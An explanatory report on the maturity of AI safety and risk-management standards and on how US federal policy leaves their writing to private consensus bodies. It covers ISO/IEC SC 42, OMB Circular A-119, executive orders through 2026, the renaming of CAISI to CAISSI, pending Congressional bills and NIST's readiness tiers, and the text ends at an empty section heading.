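# Technical standards for AI safety and risk management: how mature they are and how US federal policy shapes them

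## What technical standards are and why AI is a hard case

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to describe, make, test or manage something, so that different people can do it the same way. Standards fix the proportions of A4 paper, the dimensions of electrical plugs and the routines that food factories follow to keep their products safe. For about a decade, standards bodies have also been writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI). These define terms, set rules for how a company should manage the risks of its AI systems, and describe methods for testing those systems. Legislators and regulators tend to write about AI in broad terms such as fairness or robustness, and many look to standards for the detail.

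### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary that two international standards organisations published in 2004. It defines a standard as a document that the people involved have agreed on by consensus and that a recognised body has approved. The document gives rules, guidelines or characteristics that people can use again and again, and its aim is "the optimum degree of order in a given context". *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) uses the same definition. In that plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, sets out how the United States should take part in AI standards work around the world. The requirement for consensus and approval matters most here, because it excludes any document that a single organisation writes and publishes on its own authority.

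That separates a standard from several things that people often confuse with it. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds people whether or not they agreed to it, while companies mostly adopt standards by choice. The distinction is less clear when a law refers to a standard. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the European Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had listed EN 18286:2026, a quality-management standard for high-risk AI, in the EU's Official Journal. Listing gives a standard legal weight because a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, though the company may still choose another way to comply.

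An agency guideline is advice that no standards body has approved. The best-known American example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the agency published in January 2023 for voluntary use. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a slide deck from March 2026, also distinguishes the agency's guidelines from standards proper. In everyday usage, people call both "standards." IEEE's *Nist Standards*, for instance, applies the name "NIST standards" to everything from information-processing standards, which can bind federal agencies, to special publications, which nobody is required to follow.

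A company policy has an even narrower base, since one firm writes and approves it and can change it at any time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare models. NIST groups benchmarks with datasets and sample implementations as tools that help people apply a standard. A benchmark does not by itself set the score a model needs for a particular use.

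### The main kinds

**Terminology standards** define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, does this for AI, which is hard to define. It describes an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The 2024 definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, also allows for implicit objectives and adds that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment. A system that picked up an unintended goal in training arguably fits the OECD's wording better. NIST compares these definitions with two American ones and concludes that no perfectly clean distinction exists between AI and other software. Work on an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) was under way by 2024.

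Official US terminology changed again in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). NIST's *Super intelligence* reflects the change. The agency's centre for evaluating advanced models, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In NIST's recent documents, "AI" and "super intelligence" refer to the same technology.

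**Process standards** set out what an organisation must do, without setting a result that its product must reach. A typical requirement is to keep a register of risks. The leading AI example, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and regular reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work.

**Test-method standards** specify how to measure something. ASTM, an American standards body, defines a test method as "a definitive procedure that produces a test result". An AI example is ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers how to assess a machine-learning model that sorts items into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail.

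**Performance standards** go further and set the result a product must achieve. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* gives the example of an accuracy threshold above which a medical device counts as safe to use. A hypothetical AI standard could require software that reads skin photographs to catch a fixed share of melanomas on an agreed set of images, while leaving the developer free to choose how to build it. NIST favors such standards in principle because they leave room for new methods.

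The kinds of standards depend on one another. Setting a pass mark requires an agreed test, which in turn requires agreed terms. NIST acknowledges that AI mostly lacks the measurements that performance standards would need, and argues that this makes process frameworks more important in the meantime. By June 2024, SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards, had published 28 documents, of which NIST counted three as focused on measurement. Eleven of the 28 were technical reports, which survey a subject and impose no requirements. Of the 33 projects then in progress, four were about measurement. The balance may have shifted since, but for most of the period when governments were turning to AI standards, those standards were largely about concepts and management.

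Standards also differ in breadth. A horizontal standard applies across industries. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, can be used by a bank or a hospital. A sector-specific (or vertical) standard meets the needs of one field. SAE International, an engineers' association, is writing AI standards for aircraft and road vehicles, and the Consumer Technology Association has published several for health care. Horizontal standards save each industry from starting afresh, but they have to be general because the people who write them can't assume much about what the system does or whom it might hurt. Committees try to address this through formal liaisons. ISO's list of committees entitled to see SC 42's documents includes those for radiotherapy equipment, nuclear instrumentation, financial services, and lifts and escalators.

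### Who writes them

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, write standards for worldwide use. Their members are national bodies, one for each country. The two run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. They set up its AI subcommittee, SC 42, in 2017, and it first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). In late 2024 its five main working groups had leaders from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, which gives some idea of how many governments and industries its standards affect. By mid-2026 ISO credited SC 42 with 59 standards.

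The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, is the American member of ISO. It accredits other American bodies to develop standards and provides SC 42's secretariat. The detailed American position on AI comes from INCITS/AI, a separate committee led by the private sector. NIST describes this committee as the US representative in SC 42.

IEEE, a professional association for engineers, runs a standards programme outside the ISO system. In 2016 it began a series of projects on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems, and it has since added work on explaining AI decisions and on how organisations should govern their use of AI.

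CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. CEN's members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. In 2020 CEN and CENELEC created a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which adopts some international standards and writes other standards to support EU law. People from outside Europe can't always take part freely.

NIST staff do research that standards may later draw on, sit on standards committees and help companies apply the finished text. One of them is an editor of an SC 42 project on a common data format for reporting AI incidents. Despite its name, NIST is not a standards body in the sense of Guide 2, and as a non-regulatory agency it does not police companies. When it drafts material that it hopes will become a standard, it has to submit the draft to the private system like anyone else. NIST contrasts this arrangement with the more government-led systems of the European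 Union and China. The preference for the private system has outlasted a change of president, since *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) is an April 2025 reissue of the 2024 plan with minor editorial updates.

### How AI standards differ from a plug or a Wi-Fi protocol

Many of the most successful standards are needed for a technology to work at all. A plug with the wrong pins doesn't fit the socket, and a laptop that departs from the Wi-Fi protocol doesn't connect. Manufacturers therefore have a strong reason to follow the standard, and people quickly notice a bad one because products don't work together.

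Most AI systems don't need AI standards to work, so a company can train and sell a model without following any. NIST infers that AI standards have tended to arrive once a technique is already spreading, and that they help people agree on terms, set norms for governance and compare measurements. The lag can be long. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reports that Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, told a Washington conference in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older, predictive systems. By then companies were already deploying agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

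Writing standards faster would not solve this problem alone, because a standard can also come too early. NIST's plan warns that a standard written ahead of the science may impede innovation and bring little benefit, while one written too late may come after the technology has developed in a different direction or the leading firms' own methods have become entrenched. As a compromise, the plan suggests publishing guidelines and technical reports first. These take less time because they require less agreement, and a committee can build on them later.

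The second difference is that AI standards have to deal with people as well as machines, a combination NIST calls "sociotechnical". Whether a tool that ranks job applicants treats them fairly depends on its code and data, but also on who applies, what the recruiter does with the ranking and whether a rejected applicant can complain. An engineer can test a plug on a bench but can't test all of these factors that way. The experts who understand the recruiter's behaviour are also often not the ones who understand the model.

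Third, governments and companies expect AI standards to put broad principles into practice. International bodies such as the OECD and the G7 have issued statements of what AI ought to be, and NIST argues that the abundance of such statements gives AI standards a social importance beyond their usual role in trade. Having to apply these principles also makes the standards harder to write. Technical experts can agree on how to calculate an error rate, but deciding how large a difference in error rates between two groups of people is acceptable is partly a moral and political matter that further measurement won't settle.

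The contrast with Wi-Fi is a matter of degree, and AI agents are narrowing it. An agent that books travel or moves money has to identify itself to other software and exchange instructions with it, which is a classic compatibility problem. In February 2026 NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative that covers interoperability, identity and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Standards for those connections may well spread as Wi-Fi did, but a common protocol only ensures that two agents can exchange instructions, not that the instructions are safe to carry out.

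### What it means for a standard to be mature

An AI product works whether or not it follows a standard, so the market gives only weak evidence of the standard's quality. Judging a standard's maturity means asking three separate questions, and a standard can do well on one and badly on another.

A topic's readiness for a standard depends partly on how settled the underlying science is. In 2024, NIST judged that recording metadata about an image's origin might be ready for a standard. It was much less sure about techniques for explaining an AI system's decisions, because researchers had proposed many but had not established how useful each one was, or for what. NIST sorts topics into tiers of readiness partly on this basis. The tiers also reflect how urgently people want a standard, so a topic can be in the top tier before the research is finished.

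Another is whether the text is precise enough to check. Two competent auditors applying the same standard to the same company should reach the same verdict. They can easily agree on whether the company keeps a written list of known risks, but they may disagree on whether it has taken appropriate measures against those risks. A precise standard can still rest on poor science. A committee could specify every detail of an accuracy test, and the test could still be a poor guide to what happens when real people use the system.

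The last question, whether using the standard reduces harm, matters most to the public and has the least evidence behind it. Most standards bodies do not track what happens to their standards after publication. They may know how many copies they have sold, which NIST calls a loose proxy at best. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST, finds no formal or shared method for measuring whether work on AI standards achieves its goals of innovation and trust. Lane proposes borrowing methods from the evaluation of public programmes. Evaluators would state in advance how the standard should bring about its benefits, take measurements before and after, and compare affected organisations with similar unaffected ones. The comparison would be hard to make because the firms that adopt a safety standard first may already have been careful,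 and AI changes so much during any study that a fall in accidents could have many causes.

There is a precedent for measuring a standard's value after its adoption. A NIST study estimated that the agency's Advanced Encryption Standard had an economic impact of at least $250 billion over 20 years. But that figure covers economic benefit, and encryption is a narrower subject than the behaviour of AI in society. None of the SC 42 projects that NIST reviewed in 2024, finished or in progress, dealt with monitoring how deployed AI systems affect society.

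## How US federal policy decides who writes standards

NIST employs scientists who could write AI standards, but it offers its drafts to private committees and lets them decide, largely because of a 1995 law. Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act requires federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies rather than their own, unless that would conflict with another law or be impractical. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies on the president's behalf, explains how to apply the rule in Circular A-119. Congress took the policy from an earlier version of that circular. OMB (2016) issued the current version in January 2016 to replace one from 1998.

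### What an agency must use, and when it may depart

The rule applies when an agency writes a regulation, buys something or runs a programme. Suppose a department is buying software to sort benefit claims and wants proof that it is accurate. The department first looks for a voluntary consensus standard for testing accuracy. If a suitable one exists, the department must use it instead of a government-unique standard, one the government develops for its own use. Referring to the standard in the contract counts as using it.

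The exceptions are broad, and each agency judges for itself whether they apply. OMB treats a standard as impractical if it would not meet the agency's needs, or would be infeasible, ineffective or more burdensome than another standard. An agency that rejects the consensus standard should next consider other standards that the market widely uses, such as a specification from a group of companies. If it still prefers a government-unique standard, it must explain why in a report sent to OMB through NIST.

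The 1995 Act makes it harder for agencies to ignore a good AI standard, but when no suitable consensus standard exists, they can adopt some other standard, write one, or ask a standards body to take up the subject. Agencies that want to test AI will often be in this position, because most of the published AI standards deal with concepts and management.

The Act also does not decide how safe is safe enough. Agencies keep whatever legal power they have to set the level of acceptable risk, so a regulator could adopt a privately developed method for measuring error rates and add its own limit. OMB expects agencies to ordinarily give more scrutiny to standards built on "less objective" factors than to units and test methods that are mainly empirical. By that reasoning, a standard on how to review a hiring tool for fairness deserves a closer look than one on how to calculate the tool's error rate.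 The definition of a standard excludes institutional codes of ethics.

Section 12(d) also requires agencies to consult consensus bodies, and to participate in their work when this serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. Federal staff can vote on committees and sit on the boards of standards bodies. According to NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents*, NIST's role is to coordinate this involvement, guide agencies on their reporting and promote the use of standards from outside government.

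### What a consensus body has to do

A private group that publishes standards qualifies as a voluntary consensus body only if its procedures have the five attributes OMB looks for. In 2000, the World Trade Organization (WTO) committee on technical barriers to trade adopted a similar list of six principles for bodies that write international standards.

| Attribute in Circular A-119 | What it requires | Nearest WTO principle |
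|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on equal terms and can see how the process works | Openness (to the relevant bodies of all WTO members) and transparency |
| Balance | A broad range of parties has a meaningful part, and no single interest dominates | Impartiality (no favour to a particular supplier, country or region) |
| Due process | Public written procedures, notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to other people's objections and a fair way to resolve conflicts | Transparency, which includes time for written comments |
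| Appeals | An impartial hearing for complaints about procedure | No separate principle |
| Consensus | General agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of objections | Consensus, which the WTO pairs with impartiality |
| No equivalent | | Effectiveness and relevance (standards answer real regulatory and market needs and keep up with science) |
| No equivalent | | Coherence (international bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another) |
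| No equivalent | | Development dimension (poorer countries can take part in practice) |

OMB's list is mostly about interests within a committee, such as manufacturers and consumers, while the WTO's is mostly about countries. All five of OMB's attributes concern procedure, so a body can meet them and still publish a test based on poor science. The body is required to offer appeals only on whether it followed its own rules. The check on quality comes later, when an agency decides whether to use the standard. OMB wants the agency to consider how much the standard protects the public and whether its wording is clear.

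The WTO principles matter because a trade treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, commits the United States to base its technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If the government ignored an ISO standard when regulating AI products, it might therefore have to justify the rule under trade law as well as report to OMB. The treaty does not cover services, so it is less certain to apply to AI that customers use through a website.

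The treaty does not list approved international bodies. OMB reads it to mean that a voluntary consensus standard can count as international if its developer followed the six principles. This allows an American professional association such as IEEE to seek the same standing in trade law as ISO.

### One agency's choice: labels for button batteries

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, recently had to choose between private standards and a rule of its own for button batteries. These small, coin-shaped cells are used in remote controls and toys, and they can badly injure a child who swallows one. Congress passed Reese's Law, which requires warning labels, among other things. The commission explains its reasoning in the agency reports that accompany Reczek (2025), *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, NIST's yearly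 account to OMB.

For products that contain these batteries, the commission judged a private standard, UL 4200A from the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, to be adequate and incorporated it into the regulation by reference. But UL 4200A had no requirements for the packaging of batteries sold separately. Staff reviewed 14 documents, including American, international and Australian ones, and concluded that none alone met the statute's labelling requirements. The commission then wrote its own labelling rule, drawing on several of the 14, and reported it as a new government-unique standard.

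In two older cases, the commission departed from private standards for other reasons. In 2000 it issued rules on bunk beds that went beyond an ASTM standard to better protect children from getting trapped. In 2003 it rejected a private standard on lead in candle wicks because it found the standard "technically unsound" and thought too few manufacturers would comply. In both cases the commission could judge the private standard against its legal duty to protect consumers.

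### What the count of 83 leaves out

Such departures are rare in the official figures. For the fiscal year ending in September 2024, 23 agencies reported to NIST. Two added one government-unique standard each: the battery label rule, and test conditions from the Federal Trade Commission. No agency withdrew any, which left 83 in force. Reczek takes this as a sign that the law works, since agencies keep looking for chances to replace their own standards with private ones, but a year with no replacements is weak evidence for that.

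The total leaves out the Defense Department and NASA, which report by category under a different procedure. It also counts exceptions without showing how many consensus standards agencies use. The Access Board, a small agency that deals with disability access, refers to about 25 in its guidelines and standards. The reporting isn't always careful, either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's form gives its current total as zero, directly above a list of three.

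For AI, the biggest gap is that an agency doesn't have to report a government-unique standard when no similar private one exists. If an agency wrote its own chatbot test because no committee had produced one, the test wouldn't be counted. The AI RMF probably isn't counted either, since NIST wrote it for anyone to use voluntarily. The figure of 83 is therefore a poor measure of how far the government shapes AI practice, and it doesn't measure whether the private standards agencies use protect anyone.

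### AI policy since 2019

Presidents since 2019 have disagreed about the purpose of AI policy, but all of them have left private bodies to write the standards. In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which instructed NIST to plan how the government should take part in developing AI standards. NIST's plan, published that August, called for deeper and more consistent federal involvement, with the private sector still in the lead.

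Congress then passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. The Act directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework for AI risk, which became the AI RMF. It also defined AI in federal law, and presidents of both parties have since used that definition in their executive orders.

The Biden administration kept the private system and increased federal support for it. In its May 2023 national standards strategy, which covered AI and other emerging technologies, it promised more money for the research behind standards and more help for people to take part in writing them. It did so partly because it worried that rival governments were trying to steer international standards.

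Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), was more forceful. In it, President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and directed NIST to write a long list of guidelines. But the order did not make writing AI standards the government's job. In the 2024 plan for global engagement, which the order commissioned, NIST again backed private leadership.

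Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025. Order 14179, which followed, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, according to the Federal Register (2025). The action plan came out in July. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House document, summarizes it as calling for "examining and removing onerous regulations". The action plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF. The plan for global engagement on standards, commissioned under Order 14110, remained in place after that order was revoked.

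The most important order of 2026 for AI risk is Executive Order 14409, issued in June. It commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector", mainly on protecting computer systems and American technology (Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as defending them against cyberattacks. The order puts the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments in charge of work on securing the deployment of frontier models, and requires them to consult NIST and other agencies.

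NIST now calls its approach to AI standards "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary", a description that also fits the 2019 plan. Since 2019, the government has changed which risks it wants standards to address and how openly it treats standards as a contest between countries.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The history of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up at NIST in late 2023, shows the same shift. In 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results and didn't cover every frontier company.

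On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was converting the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The full title of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The new name dropped "Safety", but much of the work continued. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reproduced the centre's task list at the time, which included making voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards.

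NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same duties under the office's current name, in use since autumn 2026. The office's evaluations concentrate on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. These are narrower than the concerns about fairness and social harm found in much of the work on AI standards.

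The centre is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. That second aim fits poorly with the WTO principle that the process should favour no country. American experts can win arguments in an open committee without breaking that principle, but experts from elsewhere may be warier of American proposals if the US says it is seeking dominance.

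CAISI's remit is to help industry write standards, not to issue them, and its main work of this kind is the AI Agent Standards Initiative. However, it does publish guidelines in its own name. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for evaluating "SI-driven uplift", which broadly means how much AI adds to what people can do.

### What the renaming order does to legal definitions

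The new name comes from *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, an order the White House (2026) published on 29 September. It applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, where the short form is now SI. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order changes the vocabulary but not the law. It covers only non-statutory documents, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations or contracts.

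The order also keeps the existing legal category, defining super intelligence as whatever current statute calls artificial intelligence. That statute, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, applies the term to any machine-based system that works towards goals set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. A program that predicts when a factory machine will need repair therefore now counts as super intelligence in federal documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that AI companies mostly use the one-word form, "superintelligence", for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

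Even the federal government uses the terms inconsistently. Giella found that a State Department page on the AI supply chain described it as an effort on "super intelligence" and later used "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence." International standards such as ISO/IEC 22989 also use the older term, so a company that reads both federal guidance and an ISO standard has to know that they are about the same thing.

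For now this is mostly a nuisance. It could become a legal problem if Congress defined super intelligence (SI) separately, because some systems might then be AI but not SI, and companies would have to work out which rules applied. The science adviser's proposals for a federal definition and any changes to existing statutes were due by 28 November.

### Bills that would change the voluntary model

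The Commerce Department created both the AI Safety Institute and its successor, CAISI, and could redirect the centre again as easily as it did in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed CAISI's creation, but its president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers now had to make sure the centre had "sufficient resources and authority".

Congress has considered giving CAISI a basis in law. In early June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House proposed writing existing AI programmes into law while overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Later that month the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).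 A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish but would not in itself oblige any company to follow a standard or submit to a test.

By the autumn some legislators wanted more than that. In October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had proposed principles that included a federal role in testing. By early December there were three proposals with more detail. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

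The bills differ on who would set the standards and who would check companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to verify what companies do. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use independent verifiers, but would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards that the government sets. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The 1995 Act would not prevent any of this, because its preference for private standards does not apply where another law requires something different. The delay might be more of a problem, since most of the draft's provisions would take effect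 only after 18 months. The draft has one Republican sponsor, while the other two have none.

The administration's position has become harder to describe as purely voluntary. When the White House launched the renaming order and an accord with industry, the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

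By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as formalising what the administration already does. Auditors need criteria to audit against, and a consensus committee could not write them in the few weeks before the deadline.

### The argument over private leadership

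Supporters of the private system argue first that the engineers who know how a product works and fails are mostly in industry, and that a government that relies on them doesn't have to pay for that knowledge twice. OMB gives this as a reason for the policy, along with lower costs for agencies and the companies they regulate. Comments on OMB's 2016 revision "overwhelmingly" favoured keeping the preference for private standards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies and standards bodies that benefit from the policy were well represented among the commenters.

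Companies know most about their own AI models, but they don't have all the expertise that standards need. The effects of a hiring tool or a chatbot show up among applicants and users, and a committee of developers may know little about those effects. OMB addresses this by requiring balance on committees, and government staff can help meet that requirement by taking part. Consumer Product Safety Commission staff, for instance, worked on voluntary standards for 88 products or hazards in fiscal 2024. Whether AI committees are balanced in practice depends partly on who can afford to attend.

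A second reason for private leadership is that companies are more likely to follow a standard they helped write and know to be workable, and they can start before any legislature acts. This is probably the best argument for voluntary standards in a field where most developers would otherwise have no common rules. But it depends on companies wanting to do what the standard requires. The commission rejected the candle-wick standard partly because it expected most manufacturers to ignore it, and AI companies could likewise ignore a standard that delayed a profitable release.

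The trade argument is that a company is better off meeting one international standard than dozens of national ones, and that an agency writing its own standard risks creating a barrier to imports. Critics can reply that this favours whatever the international committee agreed on, even if it is weak. The treaty lets a country depart from an international standard that would be ineffective, but the country has to be ready to defend its choice.

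The most common complaint about consensus standards is that they take too long to develop for a technology that changes every few months. Defenders answer that government rule-making is slow too, and that agencies can publish guidelines in the meantime. Both points are fair, but guidelines skip the open process and the search for agreement that are supposed to justify private standards. The consensus system therefore decides less as the government relies more on guidelines.

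Industry influence is a harder problem, because a committee can follow every procedure and still lean towards the companies that can send the most staff. OMB acknowledges that fees and ways of taking part can keep out small firms, public interest groups and ordinary citizens, and it tells agencies to weigh such barriers before they use a standard. Many standards are copyrighted, so when a regulation refers to one, people may have to pay to read a rule that binds them. Some standards bodies now offer free read-only copies. Agencies must explain in their rules how people can get the text, but OMB does not require that access be free.

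The last objection is that no private body has to write a standard. The 1995 Act tells agencies what to do once a private standard exists, but a committee whose members don't want a standard on some risk can decline to write one. The usual reply is that an agency can step in, as the commission did in the button-battery case. But the commission could do so because Congress had given it a statute to enforce and the power to make rules. NIST has no such power over AI companies, and no federal agency is responsible for AI across all its uses, though regulators of particular products, such as medical devices, can still act within their own fields. General-purpose models therefore largely lack the fallback that makes private leadership tolerable elsewhere. Each of the three bills now before Congress would create a version of it.

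## How NIST judges readiness and prepares topics for standards bodies

NIST can't make a private committee write a standard, but it can suggest topics and supply a text to start from. Its July 2024 plan for global engagement on AI standards ranked topics by how urgently they needed a standard and how ready they were for one. In March 2025, NIST began a project to prepare "zero drafts", full preliminary texts that it will offer to a standards body. Writing these drafts has been a stricter test of readiness than the ranking.

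### The criteria and the tiers

NIST ranked topics on four criteria:

- Need: experts and others with a stake recognise a well-defined need for an international standard.
- Global involvement: participation from many countries would make the standard better, quicker to write or more widely used.
- Timing: a standard would do much more good soon than later, for instance because other standards would build on it.
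- Science: enough scientific work exists, or could be done, to support a technically robust standard.

The science criterion is fairly loose, because a topic can meet it on the promise of future research. NIST applied all four criteria "qualitatively", without scores or weights, and gave no rule for a topic with strong demand but weak science. Its evidence of need came from listening sessions and voluntary written submissions, including 57 comments on a draft of the plan. The commenters listed by NIST (2024) include OpenAI, Lockheed Martin, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a group of states led by Tennessee's attorney general.

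NIST placed eight topics in the top tier, "urgently needed and ready for standardization". A topic qualified if the science was strong enough on at least one of its sub-topics, so the tier also includes much that NIST considers unready.

| Top-tier topic | What has a good basis for a standard | What needs more work first |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Newer terms such as fine-tuning and model openness | Nothing named |
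| Testing methods and metrics | General methods, such as showing that a test measures what it is meant to; tests for bias | Red-teaming protocols; effects on people in realistic settings; how well safeguards work; which tests suit safety risks |
| Origins of digital content | Metadata (possibly) | Watermarking; detection of synthetic content |
| Risk management | Existing frameworks, with updates for new technology and particular uses | How an organisation should set and apply its risk tolerance |
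| Security and privacy | Many topics, including defences against attacks specific to AI | Nothing named |
| Transparency between developers and users | Model cards, data cards and similar disclosures by developers | Ways for users to report problems back to developers |
| Training data | Data quality and management | Nothing named, though committees are still adapting older work to new kinds of dataset |
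| Incident response | What counts as an incident and how to share reports (some basis) | Which plans suit which incidents; fit with each industry's rules |

The row on digital content shows that closely related techniques can differ in readiness. Metadata is a record of an image's history attached to the file, and a committee can specify its format and check whether a file complies. A watermark is a signal hidden in the image itself. It's only useful if it survives cropping, compression and deliberate attempts to remove it, so a committee needs evidence of how well each watermarking technique works.

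The row on testing matters most for AI safety. NIST thought general test methods were ready for standardisation, but not protocols for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It also thought researchers did not know which tests work best for some kinds of safety risk. A legislator who read only the tier's name could easily conclude, wrongly, that NIST considered safety tests ready.

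By "ready", NIST seems to have meant only that work on a standard could begin. Part of the groundwork it cited for testing standards was its own AI 200-2, which it had not yet published. The first public draft appeared in August 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Earlier that year, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for sound AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". This doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, because a committee can start on general methods before everyday practice is consistent.

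NIST's middle tier contains topics with a clear need for standards but too little groundwork. One is measuring the energy and other resources that AI models consume. The others are conformity assessment and shared datasets for testing, which have to wait for other standards because nobody can certify compliance with a standard that doesn't exist, or settle on test data before agreeing what to test. The bottom tier contains topics that need significant foundational research: techniques for explaining AI decisions, the division of work between people and AI systems, and the measurement of AI hardware.

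NIST kept the ranking when it reissued the plan in 2025, and Lane's January 2026 report for NIST still lists terminology, testing and risk management among the urgent topics. In March 2026 NIST held a webinar on its priorities for AI standards.

### How the criteria lead to a verdict

NIST published no scorecard, but the reasons it gives make it possible to reconstruct roughly how a topic ends up in a tier.

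Documentation of datasets and models is the easy case because all the criteria favour standardising it. A company that builds on someone else's model needs to know what data went into it, how it performed in tests and what its developer meant it for. Lawmakers want this information too, and Congress.wiki's *READ AI Models Act* summarises a December 2025 House bill that would have NIST pilot and publish a documentation template. Global involvement helps because models cross borders and a common format becomes more useful as more developers adopt it. Starting early also makes sense because many templates already exist and they don't match. NIST considers model cards (short structured summaries of a model) and similar tools well studied.

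Red-teaming is harder to judge. NIST lists it among the newer terms that need an agreed definition, so there is clearly some demand. But the criterion asks for a well-defined need, and people use the word for different activities. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a testing standard notes that some common uses of the term in AI conflict with other uses, both in AI and in other fields. A committee that took up red-teaming would first have to decide what it was standardising. Global involvement and timing count in its favour, because shared protocols would let a customer in one country rely on results from another, and it would be better to have them sooner. The state of the science counts against it, because NIST thought the protocols might need further work. Judged alone, red-teaming would probably belong in the middle tier, but it is in the top tier because NIST kept each topic's sub-topics together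 for ease of explanation.

NIST divides the third case, interpretability, into two parts. Explainability means giving information about how a system reached a decision, and interpretability means helping people understand how to act on the output. Many people affected by AI decisions would like both, but NIST suggests that testing and transparency might bring similar benefits, so the need for a separate standard is less certain. The science is weaker still, because it isn't clear which techniques help which people. International participation and an early start wouldn't fix that, so the topic belongs in the bottom tier.

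In these cases the science criterion does most of the sorting. That seems right, but NIST never said how much evidence is enough.

### What a rigorous test would need

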